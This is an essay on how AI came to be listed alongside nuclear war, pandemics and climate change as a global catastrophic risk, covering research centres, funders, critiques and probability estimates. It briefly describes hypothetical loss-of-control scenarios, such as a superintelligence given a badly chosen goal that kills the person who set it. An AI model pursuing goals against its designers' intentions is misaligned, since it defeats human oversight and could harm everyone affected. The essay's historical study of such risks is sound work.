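# How grouping AI with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change shaped the case for AI risk

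## How AI joined the list of global catastrophes

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are the usual examples. Since the early 2000s, a small academic field has added artificial intelligence (AI) to the list, followed by funders, campaigners and lawmakers. People might use AI systems to do enormous harm, which the literature calls misuse, or an advanced system might act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, which is called loss of control.

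No AI system has yet killed millions of people, so the case for grouping AI with plagues and wars rests on argument rather than a record of past disasters. Particular people decided, at particular times, to put AI under the same heading, budget or research programme as these other threats. Part of the case for worrying about AI predates those decisions and doesn't depend on them.

### What counts as a catastrophe

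Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, date the phrase "global catastrophic risk" to 2008, when the philosopher Bostrom and the astronomer Cirkovic edited a book called *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) conceded that the term has no sharp definition and used examples to show its range. A major earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage does not qualify. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of damage counts, even if some region of the world escapes it. They deliberately left everything in between vague. Ten million deaths is therefore safely inside the category rather than at its lower limit, although Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, treated it as roughly the threshold. By this measure, global catastrophes have happened many times,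 and the editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion and both world wars.

Existential risks are a narrower category than global catastrophes. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919, the "Spanish flu", killed at least 20 to 50 million people, more than the First World War and several times the toll needed to count as a global catastrophe. But only about 2 or 3 per cent of those who fell ill died, and humanity recovered. Bostrom and Cirkovic therefore chart it as a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

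Existential catastrophe also differs from extinction. Jehn and colleagues give the example of a long-lasting global dictatorship, which might qualify even though humanity survives. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simple definition that equates the two. She argues that humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so what matters is extinction that comes too early.

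The term "global catastrophic risk" has never had a settled definition. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020, collects several rival ones. One requires the death of about a tenth of humanity, or comparable damage. A tenth is some 800 million people today, eighty times the 2008 figure of 10 million, and the Spanish flu would not qualify. The funder Open Philanthropy used the term for risks bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory, which overlaps heavily with what others call existential risk.

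Whether AI belongs on the list of global catastrophes depends on how the list is defined. A list based on past death tolls would clearly include pandemics but not AI. A list limited to permanent harm would exclude most wars and plagues, but it would include a machine that nobody could stop, if one ever existed. Bostrom excluded moderate global warming and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan from the existential class because humanity could recover from either.

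### From the bomb to nuclear winter

At first the list contained only nuclear war. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, trace it back to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945, and two years later the magazine put its Doomsday Clock on the cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The idea that self-improving machines might wipe out humanity already existed, but it played no part in these warnings and was found mainly in literature. The earliest example Beard and Bronson find is an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, which he later reworked into the novel *Erewhon*.

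Environmental harm was the second catastrophe on the list. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the marine biologist Rachel Carson described the contamination of the environment by pesticides and similar substances, along with nuclear war, as the central problem of the age. Ten years later *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, modelled population, consumption, environmental damage and technology together, and concluded that growth on existing trends would reach its limits within a century. The model included technology as a variable, but not thinking machines as a hazard.

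Nuclear winter then tied the two entries together. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing dust into the upper atmosphere and cutting off sunlight. In the same decade Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a similar sequence for nuclear war: cities burn, soot rises into the stratosphere, sunlight fails to reach the ground, harvests collapse, and people far from any battlefield starve. Very large volcanic eruptions work in much the same way. Researchers now had a physical reason to study unlike dangers together, and a practical one as well, because a bigger stock of grain would help after any of them. Bostrom and Cirkovic still gave the soot as one of their main reasons for putting many dangers in one book. It has no bearing on AI at all, which arrived by another road. (The Bulletin added climate change to its reckoning for the Clock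 in 2007, and disruptive technologies, AI among them, later still.)

### The lists of 1996 to 2008

The philosopher John Leslie surveyed the ways humanity might end in *The End of the World* (1996). A catalogue of risks in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* is very probably his, since it includes the odd heading "risks from philosophy", which Beard and Torres single out in his book. It lists "disasters connected with computers" fourth among the man-made disasters, after an unwillingness to rear children, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of very small machines and materials). Leslie's *Risking human extinction* (1999) was more definite. It listed "computers replacing humans entirely" alongside nuclear and biological warfare, new diseases and runaway warming, and added that some people would welcome the replacement. The worry was that humans would give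 way to machines, perhaps willingly. The separate idea of a machine with badly chosen goals came in later.

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. The article grouped robotics, including intelligent machines, with two other new technologies, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy proposed the same remedy for all three, which was to limit the development of technologies that were too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

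Bostrom's paper of 2002 is where AI got a rank and a mechanism. It sorts existential risks by how they end. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions; in "crunches" humanity survives but never reaches its potential; "shrieks" and "whimpers" are futures in which technologically enhanced successors of humanity exist but realise little of value, or lose it slowly. Bostrom listed eleven bangs in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion and without claiming much for the order:

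1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters
9. naturally occurring disease
10. an asteroid or comet impact
11. runaway global warming

Superintelligence here means a machine far beyond human intellectual ability. The entry on it consists of three sentences and a reference. It describes designers who carelessly make a means to an end the machine's ultimate goal. Told to solve a mathematical problem, the machine turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. The order of the list looks strange now, but an early audience for the paper was a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted to nanotechnology, and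 nanotechnology fills two of the eleven places. The existential definition moved natural disease and warming, which most people would have named before any machine, down to ninth and eleventh place.

The following year Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, discussed AI in *Our Final Century* together with biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. Beard and Torres credit the book with drawing public and scholarly attention to the subject, although they have a low opinion of the odds he gave for civilisation's survival. In his foreword to the 2008 volume, Rees treated engineered pathogens in the hands of a fanatic as a concern for the next ten or twenty years. He placed superintelligent machines in a more distant future, and said readers should keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

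The 2008 volume has thirteen chapters on particular dangers. AI is covered in chapter 15, between pandemics and particle accelerators. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's Oxford centre, advertised the book on its *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, which lists AI eighth of nine dangers. Bostrom and Cirkovic introduced AI as neither an ongoing nor an imminent catastrophic risk, and as a more controversial cause for concern than pandemics. But they wrote that in the long run it might be the main challenge to the future of humanity, and that a well-designed superintelligence might remove many of the other dangers. Baum welcomed the chapter for covering an "exotic" risk, a kind that lacked strong institutional research support.

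The editors gave several reasons for treating such different dangers together, and not all of them apply to AI. One was that several of the hazards do harm through soot and dust, which AI does not. Another was that much of the damage in a disaster comes afterwards, when social order breaks down, so studying collapse helps with many hazards at once. But the editors themselves remarked that this does not apply to superintelligence as their contributor on AI pictured it, where the likely outcomes are complete safety or complete doom, with little in between. The two remaining reasons concern method. People make certain mistakes in judgement whenever they think about enormous and unfamiliar dangers, and these mistakes can be studied across cases. Attention and money are also scarce, so somebody has to compare the risks.

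The editors also refused to confine the book to dangers with good statistics, arguing that this would leave out many of the largest. AI could not have been included otherwise, because an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth can be estimated from craters, but there was no comparable evidence for a machine that nobody had built. Including AI therefore presented it as a danger that deserved study, but did not imply that the evidence was as good as for the risks in neighbouring chapters. The editors also warned against reading the number of pages as a measure of seriousness.

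### Sorting by cause, and three waves of research

A book with one chapter per danger takes a hazard-by-hazard approach, which Beard and Torres call "etiological", after the medical word for the study of causes. The researcher picks a first cause, traces the steps from it to a catastrophe and looks for a step to interrupt. This suits asteroids well, because people can find the object, calculate its path and push it aside. The method goes back to the atomic scientists and the researchers who studied nuclear winter. Beard and Torres object that it works only where a few causal paths lead to disaster and a fairly simple model can capture them. Jehn and colleagues report the same complaint from other researchers, who prefer to divide a risk, as disaster science does, into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response.

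AI was an awkward fit from the start. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks first by outcome and then by cause, so superintelligence appears several times. In one entry it kills everyone, in another it rules with faulty goals, and in a third a small group that controls the first superintelligence misuses it to set up a lasting world tyranny. The 2008 volume sorts mainly by cause and gives AI one chapter, under "risks from unintended consequences", while biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism are under "hostile acts". This format may have narrowed the subject a little. The evidence is thin, since the editors called their categories a convenience and the AI chapter's author was mainly interested in loss of control anyway.

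Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves. Beard works within the field, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Torres is among its most prominent critics, so the scheme reflects more than one camp's view. They say that the waves overlap, that many scholars have moved between them, and that no wave replaced the one before.

The first wave starts with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Beard and Torres trace its values to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and to a form of utilitarianism that holds that more happy lives are better. On these premises, the worst thing about a catastrophe is the loss of an immense future. But the technologies that could end humanity, perhaps most clearly AI, are also the ones that would bring about the hoped-for future. This made Joy's advice to give them up hard to accept,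 so the task became developing them safely.

The second wave grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the ethical view that gives great weight to the very long-term future. Effective altruists compared causes by their importance, how neglected they were and how much extra work could achieve. Many longtermists then gave priority to keeping a superintelligent machine under control. According to Beard and Torres, they did so because they thought extra effort would achieve more there than in nuclear security or climate change, where plenty of people already worked, and not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely catastrophe. Grouping AI with these other risks shaped the argument, because a cause can be called neglected only in comparison with others.

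In the third wave, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy studied how dangers interact, and most of them dropped the commitment to maximising future value. Some began to study how AI might affect society well before any superintelligence, including through malicious use. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and public policy researcher, objected to the choice of risks on the list. She called AI, asteroids and pandemics "sexy" risks, meaning that they were sudden in onset, easy to assign to a discipline and flattering to human ingenuity. Soil erosion and fresh water scarcity, which build up slowly and don't fit neatly into one discipline, had received far less of the field's attention.

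### The separate argument about machine intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the case for AI risk in 1965, long before AI was listed among global catastrophes. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises his proposal. At some point, machines would become intelligent enough to improve their own intelligence. The improved machines would then find and make further improvements that their predecessors had missed, and would soon far surpass human ability. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". If one happens, its consequences depend on the resulting machine's goals.

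Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, turned that last step into a research programme. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (Beard and Torres give 2005, which must be too late, since Bostrom's 2002 paper already cites a 2001 document from the institute's website.) Beard and Torres place Yudkowsky among the "singularitarians", optimists who believed that a runaway advance in machine intelligence was possible and desirable and wanted to help bring it about. The institute did not grow out of research on disasters. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky starts from the ambition of AI research to build a mind equal or superior to the human one and asks whether such a mind would be benevolent. He answers by discussing how to design its goals and how its psychology would differ from ours. None of his premises depends on pandemics,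 nuclear war or climate change, so someone who had never heard of those dangers could still follow and judge the argument.

The list drew on this work. Bostrom's short entry on superintelligence refers the reader to Yudkowsky for further analysis, and Yudkowsky wrote the AI chapter of the 2008 volume. That chapter distinguishes two ways to fail at building a mind. The builders might give it a goal that sounds good but is in fact worthless or terrible, or they might choose a good goal and implement it wrongly. This work also borrowed from the list, mostly vocabulary. The chapter's title describes AI as a factor in "global risk", and the title of the institute's later summary of its case includes "catastrophic risks".

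Citation patterns are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Jehn and colleagues searched a large catalogue of publications for the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", found 3,437 documents, and grouped the relevant ones by the references they share. AI and climate change overlap most with the field's founding texts. They suggest that AI's overlap is likely due to many early scholars of the field being particularly interested in AI and writing about it in those texts. If so, people already worried about AI helped to write the list of global catastrophes. Nuclear war, the oldest entry on that list, does not form its own cluster, but this may only be because nuclear specialists seldom use the two search terms. Shared references also don't establish who influenced whom.

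Claims that the grouping shaped the case for AI risk can be tested against Good's and Yudkowsky's line of thinking, which developed partly outside it. The separation was incomplete, because Bostrom belonged to both circles and the early transhumanists supplied people and ideas to each. But the grouping cannot have produced the fear of a machine that pursues the wrong goal, because Yudkowsky's institute was already working on that problem before AI had a settled place on the list of global catastrophes. The argument that AI deserved money because nuclear security and climate change already had so much, however, depended on comparing AI with other risks.

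## Research centres and funders that cover several dangers

In 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which paid researchers to compare global dangers. Four more organisations took up similar work over the next ten years: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. All five are multi-hazard centres, meaning they study several global dangers, including AI, but some do much more work on AI than others.

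### How AI outgrew its chapter at Oxford

AI was one of the risks that most worried the staff of FHI, but it was not a core part of their research until about 2010, according to Sandberg's (2024) insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. James Martin, a writer on computing who had funded a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford, provided the initial money. The European Union paid for the first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Besides Bostrom there were only three salaried researchers. Academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and an obvious home discipline. FHI's topics had none of these, so the staff took on less relevant work to bring in money.

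In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. Its chapter on AI grew into a research project and then a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where an early manuscript of the book circulated and Demis Hassabis, of the newly founded company DeepMind, gave a talk. FHI also hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety. According to Jehn and colleagues, *Superintelligence* now has more citations than Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume or Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

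Bostrom's survey of many dangers turned into a book about one of them, superintelligence, and the institute's research shifted the same way. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the grouping had an effect. Bostrom had already listed badly programmed superintelligence as a danger in 2002, so the survey can't have been the source of his concern. But it gave him the opportunity to work out the argument at length, among colleagues who were free to help.

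Sandberg's history gives a rough indication of how much of FHI's work was on AI by the end. It has about eight pages on AI risk and AI governance and about one on biological risk, though the 2008 editors' warning about page counts applies here too. FHI also kept working on other dangers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include a 2020 proposal for a British institute for biological security and a 2021 proposal for how the British government should manage risk. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, its parting statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

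### The other four centres

Seth Baum, who had reviewed the 2008 volume, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 with the risk analyst Tony Barrett. It is a small think tank, and much of its output concerns AI and nuclear war. It applied a method from its nuclear work, the fault tree, to AI. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and a colleague used fault trees to study how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake. In 2017 Barrett and Baum drew one for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. The nuclear analysis could draw on records of past false alarms. The AI tree had no comparable records to draw on, so it could set out the steps of the argument without the frequencies that make fault trees useful to engineers.

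Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER in 2012. AI is one of several research programmes there, alongside work on biological and environmental risks. In February 2018, CSER and FHI published a report on the malicious use of AI with partners that included the AI company OpenAI. The report treated AI as a dual-use technology, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful uses, and took many of its recommendations from computer security. It presented AI to security officials as a tool for criminals and hostile states, whereas *Superintelligence* had described a machine with the wrong goal.

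The Global Challenges Foundation had the least to do with AI. The Swedish financier László Szombatfalvy founded it in 2012, chiefly out of concern about climate change, environmental damage, war and poverty. In 2015 it published a report on twelve risks to civilisation, which included AI alongside extreme climate change and bad global governance, so people who read it for the climate chapter also came across AI. Dennis Pamlin wrote the report with Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI had hired in 2011 to work on AI safety.

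Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Tallinn and two others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It has campaigned on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but most of its public work has been on AI almost from the start. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, trace its beginnings to a $10 million donation from Elon Musk that paid for AI safety research, though the money arrived some months after the founding. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records a further $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy in August 2015, also for AI. Hardly any organisations then existed to receive money for AI safety research, but a donor who wanted to fund it could give to a body with a wider remit. In the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), Tegmark and Aguirre say their mission is more urgent than ever because of the race towards artificial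 general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at nearly all mental work.

### How people, methods and reputations moved

The centres shared staff and founders. Tallinn helped found two of them, and Armstrong wrote for a third while working at FHI. One of Sandberg's photographs shows Andrew Snyder-Beattie with Bostrom and Ord beside FHI's whiteboards. Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and now runs its work on biosecurity and pandemics.

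Researchers can also switch between dangers in response to events. Jehn and colleagues find that the number of publications on global catastrophic and existential risk dipped in 2020, while the number on pandemics rose. They attribute this to researchers turning from other dangers to COVID-19, though some may have just published less.

The effect on AI risk's reputation is harder to trace. When a respected scientist or an old university backs the study of catastrophes in general, AI risk may gain credibility from appearing alongside subjects that nobody finds eccentric. FHI's 2008 conference and Rees's part in founding CSER both fit this pattern. Sandberg calls the conference a milestone in building an academic community, and its speakers included Yudkowsky, who held no university post. Still, nobody can say how AI risk would have fared without being grouped with other dangers, and the book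 *Superintelligence* became well known while saying little about pandemics or nuclear weapons.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, passes advice from scholars of existential risk to the government. Cremer and Kemp point out that its report *Future Proof* repeated the recommendation in *The Precipice* for research on aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals people intend. The report presented AI to ministers as part of a package on national resilience.

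The meetings seem to have done less to draw in nuclear specialists. The 2008 volume had included the arms control expert Joseph Cirincione and the biosecurity expert Christopher Chyba alongside Yudkowsky. But Jehn and colleagues find that most research on nuclear war shares too few references with the literature on global catastrophe to be connected to it. If years of shared conferences had merged the two communities, they should have more references in common. Biology is closer, since part of the biotechnology literature in the review deals with AI and dual-use research together.

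Once a centre's AI work had grown large enough, it tended to move into a separate organisation. Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse: its researchers looked for neglected topics, showed that progress was possible, and then let a mature field develop elsewhere. FHI's programme on the governance of AI, which started in 2018, became an independent organisation in 2021. In Cambridge, Price and colleagues at CSER won £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for a separate Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. These organisations work on AI alone, so their origins in a field that also covered asteroids may not be obvious today.

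### Where the money went

Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz founded Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began funding AI safety in 2015. Its giving has two halves, one for global health and wellbeing and one for global catastrophic risks. According to the funder's explanation, reproduced in Grantable's *Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking*, staff on the health side ask how much a grant improves health or wellbeing worldwide, while staff on the catastrophe side ask how much it reduces "the chance of a catastrophic event that endangers billions of people" and often work on problems with little evidence or track record.

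The heading therefore affects how AI proposals are judged. They have to compete with proposals on engineered viruses, but not with malaria nets, which have stronger evidence of past results. The funder could have written the same lenient rule for AI alone, but it wrote the rule for a whole category that included AI.

Cremer and Kemp calculated that, as of 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks more broadly. AI received about 59 per cent of the total and biosecurity about 30 per cent. Cremer and Kemp note that not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk.

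Later totals are hard to compare with these because the headings have changed. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, which pays for work that cuts across dangers, has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. That is more than ten times the $37 million, but the two figures probably count different things, because the fund also pays for careers, fellowships and the effective altruism movement. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* fund has made more than 570 grants. The rest of the catastrophe work largely falls under biosecurity. Nuclear war and climate change have no fund of their own in this half of the organisation, and the cross-cutting fund concentrates on advanced AI and bioengineering, so the portfolio has more or less narrowed to those two dangers.

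Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The organisation's total giving grew by more than half, to over $1 billion, so the share going to this research rose from around 7 per cent to around 15 per cent. AI's full share is higher, because these figures exclude grants for AI policy and for training people. Berger does not promise another jump in 2026, and would accept slower growth if it helped to build organisations that could use more money later.

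For years Berger ran the health side and doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He changed his mind because AI systems kept improving faster than he expected, and he cites measurements of the length of software tasks they can complete. These reasons don't depend on comparing AI with pandemics. Grouping AI with other dangers helped AI safety get funding in 2015, when the case for AI risk rested mostly on argument, but it explains much less of the growth since 2024.

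The accounts also show that the boundaries between causes have blurred. In Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grant list, a $2.32 million award to Global Shield, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general, appears under potential risks from AI. When Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in 2026, it argued partly that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop biological weapons. AI's share of funding, if calculated from the grant labels, is therefore less meaningful than its precision suggests.

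Smaller donors could also give to funds that covered several dangers, but two of these came to an end in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its successor at EA Funds, which runs charitable funds for the effective altruism movement, is the Transformative AI Fund. For now, the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities in the rest of those fields and have little expertise in them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, is closing its *Emerging Challenges Fund*. According to the fund's page, it had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022 for work on AI, engineered pathogens and other extreme risks. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, which deals only with AI, had supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, to September 2025.

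The stated reasons for these closures don't quite support reading them as a verdict on grouping. The managers of the first fund wanted to step back, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* explains that donors had trusted them personally. But the replacement is an AI fund, which suggests that AI is where the staff and applicants now are. The closures directly affected one donor service, Giving What We Can. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes a general fund that had relied on these two since 2023. When its researchers looked for other funds to assess in 2026, only one of the eight they approached was ready, and that one funds nuclear weapons policy.

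### What researchers publish

AI makes up a smaller share of publications than of funding. Jehn and colleagues count about ten documents on global catastrophic or existential risk in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. Usually about a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, with climate change a close second. Other clusters cover pandemics, governance, food security after a catastrophe and biotechnology, and nearly all of them include some discussion of AI. Jehn and colleagues describe attention to AI as growing over time, but they also find that the clusters have kept fairly similar proportions since 2010, so it seems more accurate to say that AI has kept a steady share of a fast-growing literature.

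Other institutions rank the dangers very differently. The review cites Boyd and Wilson, who searched the United Nations digital library and found that 69 per cent of mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. Most other hazards scarcely appeared. Research on asteroids and ecosystem collapse is also almost missing from the catastrophe literature, though both have long been studied elsewhere.

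Part of this comes from the review's search terms, which nuclear specialists seldom use but AI risk researchers have used since the field's early days. On the other hand, much technical work on AI safety appears on web forums and never enters a scholarly catalogue, which lowers AI's count. The quarter is a fair measure of what people write about under the shared heading, but it is useless as a measure of research on each danger.

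### Cremer and Kemp's objections

The sharpest criticism of this arrangement came from two people then working within it, Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER. In *Democratising Risk*, they attack what they call the techno-utopian approach, a set of ideas they find in the field's best-known books and papers. They concede that not every publication drawing on this approach supports all of it.

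Cremer and Kemp's first premise is that the field's values are narrow. The approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, whoever enjoys it. By Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it died out after a nuclear war, but also if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put these two outcomes in the same class. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They infer only that it is risky to plan for everyone on the basis of a view so few people hold, not that the values are wrong.

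Ord had tried to avoid this problem by leaving humanity's "potential" for people to define after they have made the world safe. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can list the threats to something undefined. I think others in the field gave a better reply. Baum had argued in 2015 that most measures against global catastrophe make sense for the sake of the near future alone, and in 2023 Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people now alive, already justifies far more spending. If they are right, a government can fund work on AI risk without any view about posthumans. The premise still counts against rankings, however, because the narrower definition moved warming and natural disease below superintelligence.

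The second premise is about method. According to Cremer and Kemp, the field looks for single hazards that could kill everyone, which rewards speculation. Decades of data limit what anyone can plausibly claim about climate change, but there are no such data for AI, so a complete path to extinction is easier to describe and harder to rule out. They would instead ask how much any process adds to the overall danger, given how exposed and vulnerable people are. Their example is spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which looks safe enough on its own. But if a war or an eruption stopped the spraying for long, the warming it had masked would arrive all at once.

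Cremer and Kemp also distrust expected-value calculations. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people will one day exist, and that a project cuts the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20. The expected gain is 10^32 lives, so the project beats any ordinary charity, but so would almost any other project that someone could claim reduces the risk. Scholars they consulted replied that the risk from AI is nowhere near that small, which Cremer and Kemp dismiss as avoiding the problem. For AI, that reply looks more like an answer, because if the risk is a few per cent, the case doesn't depend on enormous numbers, and the dispute is about whether that estimate is right. The complaint about missing data now only partly holds. The measurements that persuaded Berger did not exist in 2021, but they track what AI systems can do, and the steps from there to a catastrophe still need a separate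 argument.

The third premise is about money. A few very rich donors pay for much of the field, and some hold advisory posts (Musk was on CSER's board of advisers). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had published essays with a similar vision of the future. This shows concentrated funding and a shared outlook, but not that donors changed anyone's conclusions. Cremer reported in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that December that senior scholars had privately worried that criticism would cost them funding. Later evidence points the other way, since Open Philanthropy paid for a bibliometric review by Jehn and colleagues, including Kemp, which openly states that AI dominates the field while other dangers are neglected. The review also supports part of the complaint about who takes part, finding that authors in the United States and Britain produce about 60 per cent of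 the publications and that about three quarters of all authors are men.

The last premise is that these assumptions lead to undemocratic remedies. If technological progress is both inevitable and desirable, stopping it is ruled out, and the remaining options are to build the safe versions first or to watch everybody closely. Cremer and Kemp point to Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world", which considers worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. They answer the objection that this was a thought experiment by noting that it appeared in a policy journal with a box headed "Policy Implications".

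The paper's best point about grouping is its observation, in a footnote, that scholars who would happily halt dangerous biology experiments seldom proposed halting AI. It suggests that biology may be easier to stop, though it reports no convincing argument for this, or that AI may be essential to the future these scholars want. Either way, grouping AI with biosecurity had not been enough to extend biosecurity's bans to AI. This changed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the reluctance was less inherent to multi-hazard work than the paper implies.

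Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of risks from the ethics of extinction, recruiting more widely, and putting policy recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They expect diverse groups to judge better than uniform ones, and voters to block extreme measures. Citizens are well placed to decide which risks are worth running and for whose benefit, but they have no more data than the experts on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the field's ranking of priorities depends heavily on that probability.

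## Ranking AI against other dangers by probability

Anyone who wants to spend more on reducing the risk from AI than on reducing the risks from volcanoes or viruses needs a common measure for all three. Researchers in this field mostly use the probability that a danger will cause a catastrophe of a given size by a given date, such as the death of a billion people by 2100. The size and date matter as much as the percentage, but people tend to leave them out when they repeat the number.

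*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) includes an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years is more than 10 per cent. It also includes estimates from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who gave a 20 per cent chance of "annihilation". Amodei's number is the highest of the three but may well describe the mildest outcome.

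Differences in time period make these probabilities just as hard to compare. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), from the University of Queensland, reports a survey of 272 AI experts who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI in the next five years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 per cent chance over five years would grow to about 79 per cent by 2100, which hardly anyone who estimates the long-run risk would accept. The experts may have had milder catastrophes in mind, or expected the danger to peak soon, but the percentage alone doesn't show which.

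### What each estimate rests on

Natural dangers have left a physical record. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, uses craters, astronomical observations and volcanic deposits to estimate how often two of them occur. It estimates that an asteroid about three kilometres across, large enough for global devastation, hits Earth once every 10 million years, and that a volcanic supereruption occurs once every 15,000 years. The chance over a century is therefore 1 in 100,000 for the asteroid and about 1 in 150 for the eruption.

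Our own survival also limits how dangerous nature can be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping us out in each of them, the odds of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000 the odds would be about one in seven, which is lucky but believable. (Only survivors can do this sum, which weakens it a little, but mammal species typically last around a million years, and that points the same way.)

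The record for nuclear war is much shorter. No two nuclear-armed states have fought one in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year it would be 93 per cent, so the record is compatible with either rate. But the higher rate implies a slightly more than even chance of nuclear war by 2100, and the lower one about 7 per cent. Analysts therefore also study near misses, such as the night in 1983 when a Soviet warning system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. They still have to guess how close each incident came to war. Willis and colleagues report estimates for a nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80 per cent.

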